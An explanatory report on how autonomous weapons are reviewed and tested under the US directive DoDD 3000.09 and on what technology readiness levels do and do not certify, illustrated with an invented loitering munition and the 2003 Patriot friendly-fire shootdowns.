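# Verifying autonomous military systems: robustness requirements and technology readiness levels

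## What must be shown before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have been able to do this for decades, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Newer designs use software trained on example images to recognize targets, and they search over land, where civilians are present and the enemy has reason to hide or set out decoys. Such software can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so armed forces want evidence before they put the weapon into service.

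Defence rules often use two standards for the evidence needed before an autonomous weapon is fielded. Policy on autonomous weapons requires them to be "sufficiently robust", roughly meaning that they keep working acceptably when conditions turn bad. Acquisition rules, which govern how a ministry buys equipment, use the technology readiness level (TRL), a grade from 1 to 9 for how far developers have demonstrated a technology.

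The United States has published the most detailed rules of the first kind, mainly in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as DoDD 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest known version took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on it, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

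### The directive's status in late 2026

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official public list of directives, still showed the January 2023 date in a copy from 13 August, and no reissued text had been found by early December. The department may have a revision that it has not published.

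The memorandum gives little indication of how testing will change. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous measures that include "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, with publication only "where appropriate". The White House gave no instruction on the directive's own reviews and testing duties, so either a faster or a stricter process would be consistent with the order. Worried about a faster process, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that June, warning that a hasty rewrite could endanger US and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would mitigate those risks if the new version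 shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

### An example munition and the vocabulary of testing

This section illustrates the rules with an invented loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator draws a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition. A camera feeds pictures to an image classifier, a program trained on many labelled photographs to tell armoured vehicles from everything else. When the classifier's score for an object passes a preset threshold, the munition dives on the object without waiting for approval. The operator can call off the attack while the radio link holds. If time runs out before it attacks, the munition flies to a chosen point and makes its warhead safe. Its developer claims that the munition works within an operating envelope,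 the stated conditions of place, weather, targets and countermeasures. The envelope might be open farmland in daylight, against vehicles that the enemy has not disguised.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. The example munition might be required never to leave the search area and to break off a dive within a second of the operator's command, and its classifier might have to recognise a given share of the armoured vehicles in a fixed set of test pictures. Engineers can check these requirements by analysing the code, running simulations, or flying the munition over a range with an inert warhead.

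Validation checks that a system which meets its requirements also does what its users need in the conditions of use. For example, a munition required to attack armoured vehicles meets that requirement when it attacks an armoured ambulance, which the law of war protects. Verification alone would never expose this mistake, because the mistake is in the requirement. A less serious example is an army wasting a munition on a burnt-out tank that the classifier correctly identified as a tank.

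Tests also differ in who runs them and when. Developmental testing is done by or for the developer during design, mostly to find faults while they are easy to fix. The developer of the example munition might carry its camera and classifier under a crewed aircraft and fly them past parked tanks. Operational testing puts the weapon into the hands of military users under realistic conditions, before full use. Ordinary soldiers, tired and in a hurry, would launch the munition while an opposing team jams the radio link, parks its tanks under trees and sets out inflatable decoys. Either kind of test can serve verification or validation, but operational testing is more likely to reveal the ambulance problem because someone other than the designer decides what appears in front of the camera.

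### Which weapons the directive covers

DoDD 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or not, and expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz explicitly told reporters the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

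How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous, and that depends on how the operator selects targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a class of targets or a model of tank does not. The example munition is autonomous because its operator has chosen only a class of vehicle and a patch of ground. The operator's ability to call off an attack does not change this, since the Department of Defense counts "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous too. A homing missile that a crew fires at one known column, and that locks on only after launch, is semi-autonomous, although its seeker may do much the same image recognition in flight, because the crew's procedures are meant to ensure that only the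 selected column is in view when the seeker switches on.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, except for certain uses. Weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are operator-supervised systems that select materiel targets (equipment, not people) to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, or to defend deployed remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming, are also exempt. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over a barracks would qualify for an exemption, but the example munition, which searches for its targets, would not.

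These exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use, so they can lapse without any change to the hardware. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, may not use an exempt weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. The directive also requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to ensure that programmes document each claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

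Some analysts think the scheme now focuses on the wrong systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions rather than replacing them. To see why, suppose the army moves the example munition's classifier to a server that sends coordinates to an artillery crew. The same misidentification can kill the same people, but the senior review would probably not apply because a soldier now approves each target.

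### The testing duties

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for every covered weapon, including those exempt from senior review. The requirements apply whatever the acquisition pathway (the route, fast or slow, by which a programme buys its equipment) and whether or not the secretary's staff oversees the tests. Systems must go through rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and through realistic developmental and operational testing that includes repeated cyber tests and "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so this check is only as demanding as those requirements. They must also confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

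The duties continue after initial operational testing, the first formal campaign by military users. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon's senior official for such tests) instructs programmes to collect data from the system and test later changes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive describes these changes in terms of operating states. The example munition has four obvious ones: searching, tracking, diving and standing down. A "state transition matrix" sets out which state can follow which. Suppose an update lets the munition abandon a dive and go back to searching, where earlier it could only stand down. Testers have already seen every state in the new version, but the munition can now resume searching when it is low on fuel and the operator believes the attack is over. Each new or revised state needs its own additional tests,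 and a change to the matrix, such as this one, may need a fresh operational test of the whole system.

### The two senior reviews

The senior review is in addition to this testing and the ordinary management of a weapons programme, as DoD ManTech explained when the 2023 version of the directive appeared. It happens once before formal development and again before fielding, and the directive defines both points.

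For a major defence programme, formal development begins with the Milestone B decision. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the "technology maturation and risk reduction" phase, in which developers try to settle the main technical doubts. Research before formal development faces no senior review, and Horowitz said that the directive does not cover science and technology work.

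Fielding means "making a weapon system available for, or placing it into, operational use", as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments. The definition applies to any acquisition approach, including prototyping efforts. A service that gives a brigade twenty munitions for use in combat, rather than only in an exercise, has therefore fielded them, even if it calls them prototypes.

Three officials must approve the weapon at each of two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The table lists what they must verify.

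| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interfaces, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and place | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits; otherwise the weapon stops or seeks operator input | No separate item |
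| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Safety, tampering and cyber attack | The design addresses and minimises failures | Protections are in place, with a regime to monitor changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess these qualities and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
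| Operators | No separate item | Training and doctrine are available and in use; trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | Deployment and use will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

In most rows, the requirement changes from a design or plan at the first review to something that exists by the second. For the example munition, officials at the first review would examine how the software confines the search and a schedule of trials against camouflage and decoys. By the second review, they should have the results of those trials.

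The directive does not set a pass mark. Test plans must meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. A munition with a large warhead for use near towns therefore needs stronger evidence than one for use in open desert, but officials have to decide how much stronger. The wording for the second review is even looser. The tests must "assess" the weapon's performance, but the text gives no figure for how good that performance must be. That review also has no separate item for time limits, area limits or risks to bystanders. The general policy at the front of the directive partly fills the gap by requiring testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to the limits its commander intended.

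A working group supports the three officials, with members from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel's office, the Joint Staff, the operational test office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The CDAO issues the department's guidance on testing AI in weapons. In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The CDAO therefore now reports to one of the three officials who approve the first review, an arrangement not foreseen in the 2023 text.

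Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. When reporters asked in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### When approval lapses, and when officials can waive it

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if it differs substantially from the original in any of five respects: its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, intended targets, or expected enemy countermeasures. A version of the example munition that hunts supply trucks would have different targets, and one for use in snow would have a different environment. Retraining the classifier changes the algorithm, but whether the change is substantial is a matter of judgment, and a developer who retrains every month would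 face that question each time. Adding autonomy to an older weapon that had none also requires the senior review, unless the new use is exempt.

The five re-review triggers apply to modified versions and variants. If the example munition stays the same but the enemy starts covering its tanks with a new kind of netting, the re-review clause, read literally, does not apply. Section 3 still requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor the operational environment for changes that call for more testing. However, more testing is a lesser requirement than a new decision by three senior officials.

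In cases of "urgent military need," any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent military need or set a date on which a waiver expires. A waiver can remove only the requirement for senior approval and the Section 4 rules that govern the two reviews. The testing duties in Section 3 and the duty to conduct a legal review in Section 2 still apply.

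A waiver leaves the testing requirements in Section 3 in force but weakens them. Section 3 sets no deadline for finishing the tests, and the directive ties test results to the fielding decision in Section 4, which the waiver sets aside. Other acquisition rules may supply a deadline, and the operational test office still evaluates the weapons under its oversight. If the example munition were outside that oversight, much of the judgment about whether it had been tested against enough decoys would fall to the service that wanted to field it.

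### The legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts its own reviews. DoDD 3000.09 requires the military services to ensure a legal review of each intended purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

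Such a review must settle, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at military objectives, because the law of war forbids weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. For an artillery shell, a lawyer can reason from its known accuracy and blast, and the people who fire it choose the target. In the example munition, the classifier makes part of that choice. The lawyer needs to know how often it scores a tractor or an armoured ambulance above the threshold, in what light and terrain, and how enemy interference changes those figures. Only tests can supply the answers, and they support a legal opinion only for conditions like those tested. The first senior review requires a preliminary legal review, when there may be a design and a test plan but few results, so any favourable opinion has to be conditional.

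This dependence also limits how far a ministry can speed up legal review. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it calls for legal reviews within 10 days of reviewers receiving the required information. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so the terms may have changed. For a weapon with a trained classifier, the slow part is the trials that produce the error rates. Under the September terms, these trials come before the 10 days start, unless reviewers agree to do without them.

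### Where readiness levels come in

Neither senior review requires a technology readiness level, and the 2023 directive sets no minimum. The reviews and the assessment of readiness are linked only by timing. The first review must come before formal development, which for a major programme begins at Milestone B, when acquisition officials also consider how mature its technologies are. If the example munition's classifier had a high readiness level but there was no serious plan to test it against decoys, the senior reviewers would have grounds to refuse the weapon. If the test plan was good but the classifier was immature, the objection would come from acquisition officials.

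## What does a technology readiness level certify?

The readiness levels that acquisition officials consider at Milestone B depend largely on how closely a developer's tests resembled real use. At level 4, components work together on a laboratory bench. At level 9, the finished product has worked under mission conditions. Each level applies to one technology at one date, so a munition can have an airframe at level 7 and a datalink at level 6. A high level does not certify that the design is sound. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), the main US guidance on the subject, states that the levels are "not a measure of design validity".

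### From NASA to the Pentagon

A NASA researcher devised the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The current scale has nine. The National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* still reflects the scale's origin in aerospace, with level 8 as "flight qualified" and level 9 as "flight proven". The Pentagon's current wording drops the references to flight, so the levels can also apply to a radio or a tank.

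GAO did much to bring the scale into weapons buying. Its 1999 report, *Best Practices*, covered 23 technologies from six commercial firms and five weapons programmes. The auditors asked the managers of these technologies to grade each one as of when it entered product development. GAO concluded that immature technology made delays and cost overruns more likely, and recommended wider use of the levels. The Pentagon formally endorsed the levels in 2001 and published an assessment handbook in 2003, which it revised three times before issuing the 2023 guidebook.

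### The nine levels

The table lists the Department of Defense's levels for hardware. A breadboard is a rough laboratory assembly of components that works like the final product but may look nothing like it.

| Level | What developers have done | Evidence that assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Published research on those principles |
| 2 | Proposed an application, still speculative | Papers that outline the application, with supporting analysis |
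| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical functions are feasible | Laboratory measurements compared with predictions |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together in a laboratory | Breadboard results, with an estimate of how the breadboard differs from the intended system |
| 5 | Tested the components, with realistic supporting parts, in a relevant environment | Results from a simulated operational environment, with an account of how it differs from the real one |
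| 6 | Demonstrated a representative model or prototype in a relevant environment | Results from a prototype close to the final product in performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the planned system in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or vehicle | Results of those tests, the problems found and the plans to resolve them |
| 8 | Completed the system and qualified it in its final form | Tests over the expected range of conditions, with a judgment on whether the system will meet its operational requirements |
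| 9 | Used the finished system successfully under mission conditions | Operational test reports |

Levels 5 and 6 both involve testing in a simulated environment, but level 5 needs only a component or breadboard, while level 6 needs a prototype that resembles the product. At level 7 the prototype is tested in the real environment. Level 8 normally marks the end of development, and the typical evidence for it is a developmental test of whether the finished system meets its design specifications, which is verification in the sense used above. A good report from operational testing is enough for level 9, so a weapon can reach the top of the scale before any real enemy has tried to defeat it in combat.

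In the guidebook's examples from guided weapons, tests that connect real missile components to a computer simulation of flight support level 4. A camera on a tower overlooking tactical targets might reach level 5 if the tower gives the right viewpoint and range and if motion does not matter. Motion almost always matters in missile guidance, so developers normally carry the seeker under an aircraft for level 5 and fly it on a prototype or substitute missile for level 6. Fuzes can reach level 6 only in a flight test, because the test has to include the mechanism that keeps the warhead safe until it should arm.

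Allied governments use similar scales. The *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada credits NASA and follows the Pentagon's text almost word for word, but at level 8 it says "intended system" instead of "intended weapon system". The UK Ministry of Defence and the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development in the European Union, also grade technology from 1 to 9. However, a British level 6 may rest on different tests from an American one. The Pentagon, citing GAO, cautions that organisations attach different meanings to "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" environments.

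### Relevant and operational environments

The Department of Defense defines a relevant environment as one that simulates "both the most important and most stressing aspects of the operational environment". The operational environment covers what users require of the final system and includes the vehicle, aircraft or other platform that carries it. Both environments must represent the full range of intended uses.

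Testers use a relevant environment to learn whether the design needs changes before it can meet the requirement, and an operational environment to find design problems that nobody has discovered yet. A relevant environment can therefore be artificial, with engineers choosing the difficulties they already expect. For the example munition's datalink, it might be a chamber with a jammer of known power. In an operational test, the radio would also have to work despite hills, other units' transmissions and an operator holding the antenna at the wrong angle.

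To reach level 5 or above, a technology needs more than a few demonstrations in favourable conditions. Developers must either test it across its full range of uses, or test the important uses and extend the results to the rest with accepted analytical techniques. The second approach suits airframes, because engineers have long experience of predicting flight loads from wind tunnel tests and calculations. It is harder to apply to an image classifier, because an assessor would have to identify an accepted technique for predicting the classifier's score on camouflaged tanks from its scores on uncamouflaged ones.

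Because the intended use defines the environment, the same device can have different levels for different users. The guidebook gives the example of a helmet display that projects images onto the wearer's retina. Trials with the commanders of armoured vehicles and with helicopter pilots brought it to level 6. To claim level 7 for infantry use, the military would have to test the display with soldiers on foot, who may face combat, harsh weather and long marches. Even proven equipment can need a new assessment, as a vehicle developed for the desert might before an army sends it to the jungle.

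The department advises assessors to settle what "relevant" and "operational" mean for a programme before they assign any levels. It distinguishes the external environment, such as weather, terrain, jamming and enemy fire, from the internal environment, the conditions inside the design in which a component has to work. It considers the internal environment more important for identifying and evaluating critical technologies. This priority makes sense for a turbine blade, which must survive the engine's own heat, but much of the difficulty for a target classifier comes from what the enemy puts in front of the camera.

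### How the software levels differ

The Department of Defense uses separate readiness level descriptions when a programme develops software that is itself a critical technology. Assessors may grade software together with the hardware it runs on if the programme is not developing or modifying the software, or if the software is not the reason for their concern.

The lower software levels depend partly on data. Level 2 typically involves synthetic data and level 3 "partially representative" data. At level 4, one accepted form of evidence is a stand-alone prototype that processes fully representative data sets. From level 5 upwards, the emphasis moves to architecture and integration:

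| Level | What the software descriptions add |
|---|---|
| 5 | A settled architecture; realistic problems; simulated links to other systems; processors like those expected in service |
| 6 | Full-scale, realistic problems from end to end, with partial integration into existing systems; cybersecurity checks |
| 7 | Close integration with operational equipment; measured performance under realistic workloads, users and communications |
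| 8 | Full integration; no unresolved defects in the two most serious categories and few in the third |
| 9 | Successful operational experience; engineers and procedures in place to correct faults found in service |

Software can reach level 6 in a laboratory. The hardware definition also allows a high-fidelity laboratory test at that level, but missile seekers are normally tested in flight. If assessors list the example munition's classifier as software, its developer might seek level 6 by replaying hours of recorded video through the munition's processor. Assessors who list the whole seeker as hardware would normally expect a flight test instead.

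None of the nine software descriptions mentions machine learning, although the department elsewhere calls it a rich source of new and often critical technologies. An assessor who grades a trained classifier must therefore decide what counts as representative data and whether retraining requires a new grade.

### How an assessment works

The 2023 guidebook describes a five-step assessment that the Department of Defense adopted from GAO: plan the work and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, grade them, report the findings, and use them.

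A level is assigned to a critical technology element, so the choice of elements determines what receives scrutiny. A technology is critical if the system depends on it to meet operational requirements and it is new, used in a new way, or in an area of major technical risk. The programme manager draws up a first list using two sets of questions from GAO. The technical questions include whether developers have modified the technology and whether it will operate somewhere it was not designed for. The programme questions cover whether a poor understanding of the technology could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology goes on the list if at least one answer in each set is yes. The department's examples of past critical elements include a new shell propellant, collision-avoidance algorithms for an uncrewed aircraft, and neural networks that identify unexploded ordnance.

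A team of outside experts, typically three to five, then reviews the list and proposes additions or deletions. A list that is too long spreads money too thinly, while one that is too short can omit a technology that later causes a failure. The guidebook cautions managers against leaving out a technology just because it worked before.

The manager supplies schematics, test data, analyses and access to engineers. The experts compare this evidence with the definitions and consider how closely the test article resembled the product and the test conditions resembled its use. They may agree on a level, ask for more information or, in unusual cases, conclude that the evidence cannot support any level.

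The two main qualifications for the experts are knowledge of the field and independence from the programme. They are not entirely independent, though, because the programme manager usually assembles and guides the team, briefs it on what counts as a relevant environment, and provides the documents it relies on. The department acknowledges that contractors can be too optimistic about a technology's maturity, especially before they have won a contract. If fully independent experts are unavailable, it suggests that a separate board review the team's methods and conclusions.

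Managers check the report for factual errors and can record disagreement with the grades. The report then goes through the service's acquisition executive to the under secretary for research and engineering, who gives an independent view to the official deciding on Milestone B. The under secretary also takes part in the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. The largest programmes can skip the separate report because they undergo a broader technical risk assessment, but they must still document the maturity of each critical technology.

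Experts generally consider a grade current for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. If the developer of the example munition retrains the classifier every month, a grade could be out of date before the Milestone B meeting.

For elements that fall short, the programme can write a technology maturation plan. The plan records the current levels, the tasks, costs and dates for raising them, and the results that would justify each higher level. It should also name alternative technologies and the points at which the programme would abandon the current one. According to the guidebook, it is unacceptable to find a technology immature and assume that it will mature without intervention. NASA and the Department of Energy have their own guidance on these plans, but the department has no formal policy on them.

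### What Milestone B requires

The Milestone B maturity rule in US law has never set a numerical level. Its test is whether developers have demonstrated the technology "in a relevant environment", a phrase that appears in the definitions of both level 5 and level 6. The Department of Defense resolves the ambiguity by choosing level 6 for Milestone B, and expects level 7 at Milestone C, the decision to start production. The guidebook calls both levels "required", although its introduction says that the guidance as a whole is not mandatory.

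The legal rule is weaker than it was when the department wrote the guidebook. In FindLaw's copy of the law as of January 2024, a major defence programme could not pass Milestone B until the deciding official certified the demonstration on the basis of an independent review. Congress amended the section on 23 December 2024. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official no longer has to certify the demonstration and must confirm only that it was among the "factors" considered. The amendment also removed the reference to an independent review, the ban on delegating the certification, and the procedure for waiving it.

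Under this wording, an official could consider the evidence, find that nobody had demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment, and approve the programme anyway. The official would still have to ensure that the available information justified starting formal development and that there were sound plans for reaching production. Congressional defence committees receive a written record within 15 days and can ask for the reasons.

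GAO recommends more than the law requires. According to its 2020 guide, a technology should normally reach "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7" before product development begins. GAO also warns that a programme with technologies below level 7 at its preliminary design review lacks a solid technical basis for its design. In GAO's general model, that review takes place during product development, but US defence programmes normally hold it before Milestone B, the start of formal development. If GAO's warning applies to them unchanged, they need a prototype working in its operational environment before that milestone, whereas under the Pentagon's guidance they could wait until the production decision.

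The acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026 did not alter this part of the statute. The relevant-environment factor is unchanged in a 2026 release of the U.S. Code, and *Major defense acquisition programs*, from a later release current through Public Law 119-99, keeps the heading "factors to be considered before Milestone B approval". GAO's guide predates the reforms. The Pentagon can change its own expectation of level 6 without an act of Congress, because that number comes from guidance.

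The Milestone B rule covers only major programmes, and an army might well buy a small munition by a faster route. For rapid prototyping, the guidebook recommends a shorter assessment of whether any new technology can be ready for fielding within five years. For rapid fielding of proven equipment, it recommends checking whether the intended environment is new. For urgent needs, an assessment may not be necessary unless the weapon contains technology that nobody has assessed.

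### Grading the example munition

Suppose the example munition's developer borrowed the airframe from a surveillance drone already in service. The airframe would be at level 9 in that role. But the warhead makes it heavier and a dive puts more stress on the wings, so the assessors treat the airframe as a critical technology in a new use. The radio is a new design meant to resist jamming. The developer trained the classifier on photographs of armoured vehicles in open country and tested it on separate photographs of the same kind. The developer then flew the camera and processor on a small drone that moves much like the munition. Those flights took place over farmland in daylight, with haze, low sun and steep approaches, and with tractors, lorries and an ambulance among the tanks.

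| Element | Evidence | Level | Why not higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Full-weight prototypes, launched from an army vehicle in wind and rain, completed searches and dives with inert warheads | 7 | The developer has not finished and qualified the production version |
| Datalink | A near-final radio kept its connection on a test aircraft against simulated jamming at the expected strength | 6 | It has not flown in a prototype munition under field conditions |
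| Classifier, for undisguised vehicles on open farmland | It met its required scores in the laboratory and on the substitute drone | 6 | It has not flown in a prototype munition with soldiers operating the system |
| Classifier, for farmland and woods, including nets and decoys | The same | 3, or perhaps 4 | Neither the photographs nor the flights included the hardest conditions |

The two classifier rows describe the same software and the same tests. If the army intends to use the munition only against undisguised vehicles in open country, the flights included the most demanding parts of that use, and level 6 is defensible. If the army also expects vehicles under trees and nets, with decoys nearby, the flights left out conditions required by the definition of a relevant environment, so the classifier fails the tests for levels 5 and 6. Level 4 is also questionable, because the photographs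 are then only partially representative, which matches the description of data at level 3. Assessors might still allow level 4 because the software components work together in the laboratory.

The relevant environment has to reflect the army's intended uses, so the developer cannot choose the easier definition. But the army writes the requirement, and if it specifies open farmland, the assessors can properly report level 6 even though nobody has tested the classifier near a wood. Officials who see only the number will not know that this testing is missing.

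Under the wider requirement, the programme has the three options that GAO sets out for immature technology: find a more mature alternative, discuss changing the requirement with the users, or continue development. A maturation plan for the classifier could begin with new photographs of vehicles under nets and trees. To support level 5, the developer would then fly the camera under an aircraft over woods containing hidden tanks and decoys. For level 6, the developer would repeat the trial on the substitute drone. If the scores stay too low, the plan might name operator approval of every attack as the fallback. Alternatively, the army could restrict the munition to undisguised vehicles on open farmland, and the classifier would return to level 6 without another test.

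## Why can a system with a high readiness level still fail?

Readiness levels help managers avoid building a weapon around technology that does not yet work. In 1999, GAO found that immature technology made delays and cost overruns more likely, which is a good reason to grade it. A common scale also lets an official compare a radio with a fuze without being an expert in either. According to Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, managers have used the levels in multi-million-dollar technology decisions. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, accept the "utility and value" of the levels for judging a technology before it enters a system, but propose another scale to use alongside them.

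A readiness level is weak evidence of how the finished weapon will behave in combat. It applies to one component at a time and includes no error rate. The distance between levels is undefined, and assessors seldom lower a level when the software or the enemy changes.

### Connections between components

Readiness levels don't cover the connections between technologies. Sauser and colleagues point out that NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated separately used different units, one metric and the other English.

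The example munition's classifier could have a similar fault. In the trials on the substitute drone, the classifier marked each tank's position in the picture, and engineers checked afterwards whether the mark was on the tank. If the classifier took a third of a second to process a picture, the delay would not affect its score in those trials. But the munition's autopilot has to steer by the mark, and at 60 metres a second the munition would travel 20 metres before the mark arrived. The classifier and the autopilot could both meet the requirements for level 6 while the munition misses its target. A level 7 trial, with a prototype munition, would probably expose the delay, but the Pentagon expects only level 6 at Milestone B.

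### Error rates

The readiness level definitions do not specify how many trials developers must run or what share must succeed, so each programme must set those numbers in its own requirements. A classifier that recognised all 20 tanks in a short trial and one that missed 3 tanks out of 2,000 could both be at level 6.

Rare errors matter because a weapon in use meets far more objects than it does in a trial. Suppose the classifier mistakes one tractor in every 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. A trial with 50 tractors would probably reveal no mistakes. The army then launches twenty munitions over farmland, each on a route with 300 tractors and no armoured vehicles. If the mistakes are independent, about five of the munitions will dive on a tractor.

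### The distance between levels

The readiness scale is ordinal, so it ranks technologies without measuring the gaps between them. The Pentagon's 2009 handbook warned that the levels "do not indicate the difficulty in achieving the next TRL level" (quoted in Kujawski, 2010, *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*).

For undisguised vehicles on farmland, the classifier might go from level 6 to level 7 after a few weeks of flights in a prototype munition with soldiers at the controls. For vehicles under nets and trees, the step from level 4 to level 5 might take a year of collecting photographs, or prove impossible if a good net hides everything the camera could use to recognise a tank. Because steps between levels can take such different amounts of work, a manager cannot assume that a system at level 6 is two-thirds of the way to level 9.

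### Changes after the assessment

A readiness level describes what developers have already demonstrated, so it stays the same when conditions change. Experts treat a level as current for only a few months, but nothing in the nine definitions lowers it automatically, and someone has to order a new assessment.

If the developer retrains the classifier on photographs of tanks under nets, the new version may recognise more hidden tanks but do worse on tanks in the open, or start to mistake covered haystacks for vehicles. The flights that earned level 6 tested the old classifier, so they may not predict how the new one will perform. They could also become a poor guide if the enemy used a new kind of net. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that an AI model might reach level 7 and still fail when its inputs differ from its training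 data.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system had been in service for about twenty years when the Iraq war began in March 2003. It had already seen combat in the 1991 Gulf War, so it would fit the definition of readiness level 9, although some of its parts, such as the PAC-3 interceptor missile, were newer. During the Iraq war, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

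Patriot did well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of independent advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But US units made only 11 engagements, so the two friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of them, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system.

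According to the British inquiry, on 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and fired under its self-defence rules. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had failed. Patriot's software used wide criteria for classifying objects as anti-radiation missiles, and the rules of engagement were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Patriot crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

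The Ministry of Defence's accident summary also lists firing doctrine, crew training and "Autonomous Patriot battery operation" as contributory factors. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the battery was working alone, not that the software fired without its crew, because FlightGlobal (2004) linked this mode to the battery's communications equipment.

The war also differed from the conditions for which the Army had prepared Patriot. The Defense Science Board described a largely automatic operating protocol, with operators who had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the nine ballistic missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot fire units on the ground had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown.

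Testers already knew about some of the faults. Training exercises had repeatedly shown that the IFF system performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying the objects it tracked. Later upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover the findings. The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could.

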